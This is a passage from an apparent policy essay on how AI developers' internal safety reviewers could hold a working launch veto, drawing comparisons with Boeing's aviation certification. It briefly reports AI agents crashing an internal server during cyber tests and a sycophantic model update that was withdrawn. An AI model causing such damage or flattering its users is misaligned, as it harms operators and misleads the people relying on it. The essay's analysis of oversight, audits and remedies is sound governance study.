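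Each launch that goes ahead shifts the odds towards "symbolic" by a factor of 1.1 (0.99 ÷ 0.9), and each stop shifts them towards "working" by a factor of 10. For *n* launches and *k* stops, the evidence for a working veto is

10ᵏ ÷ 1.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ

| Record | What it favours |
|---|---|
| No stops in 20 launches | Symbolic, by about 6.7 to 1 |
| One stop in 20 | Working, by about 1.6 to 1 |
| Two stops in 20 | Working, by about 18 to 1 |
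| Two stops in 50 | Neither |
| Two stops in 100 | Symbolic, by about 114 to 1 |

These figures measure the strength of the evidence, and an observer has to combine them with their prior beliefs. If someone initially thought a symbolic veto was three times as likely as a working one, two stops in 20 would lead them to think a working veto was six times as likely as a symbolic one.

OpenAI's SSC had formally delayed two models by May 2026, but the public doesn't know how many it had reviewed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. At that rate, the committee would have reviewed five or six between September 2024, when it got the power to delay models, and Kolter's testimony. Two delays would then favour a working veto over a symbolic one by roughly 70 to 1. If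 the committee also reviewed minor updates and had seen 50 models, two delays would be no evidence of a working veto.

The one-in-ten rate is also a guess, and it may be too high for a company with good engineers, because staff who expect a strict review will fix problems before the reviewer sees them. If a working veto therefore stops only one launch in 50, 20 launches without a stop favour "symbolic" by just 1.2 to 1. A clean record is then almost useless as evidence, and outsiders would have to look at what staff changed while preparing for review.

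A count also gives every launch equal weight. If 18 of the 20 launches are small updates, two are flagship models, and the reviewer stopped two of the updates, the total still favours a working veto by 18 to 1. But an outsider can learn almost nothing about flagship models from two launches with no stops, and the reviewer may have learned to object only when nobody senior minds.

Stops are also not independent of one another. OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, when the Hugging Face break-in was still recent. Two stops soon after the same scandal are weaker evidence of a lasting power than two stops in ordinary years.

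### Where the aviation comparison holds

Boeing's unit members and the employees who review AI models both depend on their employers for pay and promotion. They often know the delivery or launch date before they have the test results, so raising an unanswered question immediately puts the schedule at risk.

The company also controls the evidence. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) warns that executives may tell part-time directors only what they want to hear. Schuett adds that the people who test a model during training are often the ones building it, and that they may unintentionally play down a worrying result. Boeing's unit members had a similar problem when they received incomplete safety analyses for MCAS.

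### Where it breaks down

A unit member who refuses to sign can usually point to a standard that the design fails. AI developers have no settled standards of this kind. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

OpenAI would like developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An AI reviewer's refusal therefore rests more on judgement and is easier to dismiss, so the reviewer needs more protection than a unit member does.

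AI developers also have no licensing regulator that can grant their reviewers authority and revoke it, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether there should be one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts their 2026 proposals. OpenAI proposed a federal scheme in which the evaluator could not block a deployment. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed testing modelled on the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

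An internal reviewer who withheld evidence of safety might hold up a launch under Anthropic's proposal, the way a unit member can, but would at best gain an outside ally under OpenAI's.

A third difference is that developers can release a model in stages. An airliner cannot carry passengers until its full design is approved, whereas OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions and Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. A reviewer can therefore ask for a smaller first release, which costs the company less than a halt and is easier to obtain. A developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published.

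Staged releases also create room for evasion. Microsoft's small test release in India came before the joint board's decision. Google DeepMind's framework allows a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without the usual capability assessment, but it requires the governance function to agree first, which matters more than the size of the release.

Finally, AI developers move much faster than Boeing. The FAA's investigations of undue pressure at Boeing typically lasted about a year, long enough for an AI developer to launch three major models. An investigation that slow could lead to penalties for interfering with a decision, but it would end too late to correct the decision.

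### Remedies, judged by past failures

Most proposed remedies would have helped in some of the cases at Boeing and the AI developers and done little in others.

| Remedy | Failure it might have prevented | Failure it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| The board appoints and removes the chief reviewer | Changes to the Bard evaluation before leaders saw it | MCAS, where colleagues' reassurances settled the doubts |
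| A separate budget | The SSC's dependence on tests by management's staff | The Bing test in India |
| No release without a signature | The Bing test in India | MCAS, where the documents for signature were incomplete |
| Written reasons for overrides | The April 2025 update, launched despite testers' unease | A model that never reached the reviewers |
| Published stop counts | None directly, though they would expose a reviewer who never objects | A stop count made up of trivial launches |
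| Parallel outside evaluation | The approval of MCAS with a single sensor | A fault that neither group tested for |
| Penalties for interference | Pressure on a Boeing unit member to approve a 737 MAX | MCAS, because honest reassurance is not interference |

**Appointment by the board** would matter most for OpenAI's SAG, whose members now need the leadership's favour to serve another term. A board cannot appoint a thousand unit members, but it could appoint their supervisor. However, a board can do little to protect a safety officer in a dispute with the chief executive if it cannot win such a dispute itself. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information, and some of them then had to resign after an outcry inside and outside the company.

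**A separate budget** addresses a conflict in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which makes the same leaders responsible for deciding on launches and for providing resources for safety work. According to a report covered by Constantin, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, though OpenAI disputes this. If the SSC had controlled that team's budget, management could not have reorganised the team on its own. Williams and Freund suggest a weaker version for Anthropic, in which the company would commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals.

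**A required signature** does the most to turn advice into a veto, provided the company cannot launch without it. A developer could set up its servers to block outside users from any model version that lacks a recorded approval. The approval would name the exact version and lapse if the company retrained the model. An executive with enough access could still get around this restriction, but would have to do so deliberately and leave a trace. Williams and Freund propose requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability level, and consider such procedural commitments a relatively small burden.

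Requiring a safety officer's signature at launch would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test by 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. If OpenAI had needed a safety officer's signature to restart the tests, one person would at least have had to answer for the decision.

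**Written reasons** work best when they go to someone above the person who gives them. If OpenAI's chief executive had to send the Safety and Security Committee a signed explanation before rejecting the Safety Advisory Group's advice, the committee could intervene while it was still possible to stop the launch. The explanation would also make it harder to claim later that the reviewers had agreed. This rule would add almost no burden when executives and reviewers agree, which is probably most of the time.

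A company that publishes the number of launches its safety officer stopped should also publish the number reviewed, the length of each delay, the kind of product and any refusals that management overruled. One overruled refusal on a flagship model would reveal more than years of launches without a dispute. If the company reported only the number of stops, the officer would be tempted to block a few unimportant updates each year to raise that number.

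**Outside evaluation in parallel** borrows from the alternating weeks at Boeing, but both groups would judge the same model. The outsiders should record their verdict before they see the company's. Over several years, the number of models that insiders approved but outsiders would have held back would measure the dangers that internal reviewers let through, which a count of blocked launches cannot do.

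The benefit depends on how independent the two groups are. If each misses 30% of dangerous models for unrelated reasons, only 9% will get past both. If both rely on the same test results from the same engineers, close to 30% could. Outsiders therefore need to run some tests of their own, which is hard in the three days that Apollo Research had with a nearly final version of Astra.

**Penalties for interfering with safety officers** would fill the largest gap in the AI laws. A legislature could copy the aviation rule and let the regulator fine the executive as well as the company, since a fine too small to matter to the company could still worry an executive who had to pay it personally. The legislature would also need to require investigations to finish within days.

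No single remedy covers every failure. The best pair is the signature, which stops people from skipping or ignoring the review, and the outside evaluation, which catches some of what the reviewers miss. Neither would last long if management could replace the officer at will, so the next most important remedy is board control over the officer's appointment and removal.

### Who checks the reviewers

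Schuett proposes that AI developers set up an internal audit team that reports to the board. In the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk, the first line builds and sells the product. The second line, which would include most AI safety reviewers, advises and challenges the first. Internal auditors are the third line and check whether the other two are doing their jobs.

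An auditor tells the board how far it can trust the head of risk's report on how dangerous a model is, but would not normally stop a launch. At OpenAI, an auditor could have told the directors that testers had one week to assess GPT-4o, or that Microsoft had begun a test without approval. Schuett also thinks auditors could receive complaints from whistleblowers.

Studies of other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett cautions that auditing adds friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. Schuett also admits that it is hard to tell whether auditors would have changed anything in OpenAI's 2023 boardroom crisis.

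Gomez and colleagues work out what such a team might examine. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive, delay releases and quickly go out of date. Audits of governance, including release gates and the controls on overrides, are cheaper and stay useful for longer. An auditor could take last year's launches and check whether each approval came before the release, covered the version customers received, and reflected what the reviewers had written. That work requires little knowledge of machine learning. Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that anyone now does it at AI developers, since outside assessments mostly cover particular models or computer security.

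Williams and Freund report that under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a third party checks each year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. A yearly check would come after about three major releases, so it can improve the procedure but comes too late to change a particular launch decision.

The EU also expects board-level oversight. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, requires a company to assign responsibility for assessing whether its risk management works and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI makes the directors of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks for EU purposes. It is unclear how much those directors can influence a launch decision made in San Francisco.

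### Objections to a stronger veto

A safety officer with a real veto may be too cautious. People will blame an officer who approves a model that causes a disaster, but few will notice one who delays a useful model by a month, even if the delay deprives patients of a treatment or companies of a security fix. Most known cases show too little caution, but needless delays are rarely reported.

OpenAI prevents indefinite delay by denying the SAG any power to "filibuster", but this also removes the veto. A time limit would be better. A stop could lapse after 30 days unless the board renewed it, so that one person could not block a product forever and the executives could not end the delay by themselves. In the first section's example, a 30-day stop would still defer about $1.1 billion in revenue, enough to make the officer's objection hard to ignore.

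Developers also worry, reasonably, about losing ground to less careful rivals. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards do much less for society unless the whole industry adopts them. But competition is a far stronger argument against a pause of many months than against a week of extra tests. Because executives can use it to excuse almost any launch, it should be weighed by someone other than the person who wants to launch.

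Anthropic partly follows this principle by requiring its board and Trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on what rivals are doing. OpenAI instead sets conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. It must find that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. But OpenAI's leadership decides whether it has met those conditions.

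Independence can also cut reviewers off from the technical work they judge. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* found signs of this at Boeing after the company reorganised its ODA unit. Some engineers hesitated to discuss compliance with unit members, and some employees thought a heated technical argument might count as interference. Unit members outside Washington state felt isolated. The panel warned that the engineering might suffer where engineers could not talk openly with unit members during the design phase.

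This is a serious problem for AI developers, because much of the evidence about a new model is known mainly to the people who trained it. Airbus offers a partial solution: its verification engineers advise designers but don't design anything themselves. A reviewer at an AI developer could attend training meetings and suggest tests from the start, as long as someone else signed off on any safeguard the reviewer had helped to build. Boeing's panel similarly recommended that the company make clear that unit members can mentor designers without compromising their independence.

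The last objection is that a veto blurs responsibility. If a safety officer must approve every launch, product managers may decide that safety is the officer's job and stop looking for problems themselves. More reviewers can make this worse. Schuett notes that boards with many uncoordinated sources of assurance can suffer from "assurance fatigue" while some risks go unexamined. Even the 737 MAX's chief project engineer said he had relied on other engineers when he approved the more powerful version of MCAS.

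In the Three Lines Model, the people who make the product remain responsible for its risks, even when others check those risks. A developer could apply this by having the executive in charge of a launch first sign a statement explaining why the model is safe enough to release. The safety officer would then approve or reject that statement. If the model later caused harm, the executive could not claim to have left the question to the safety officer.
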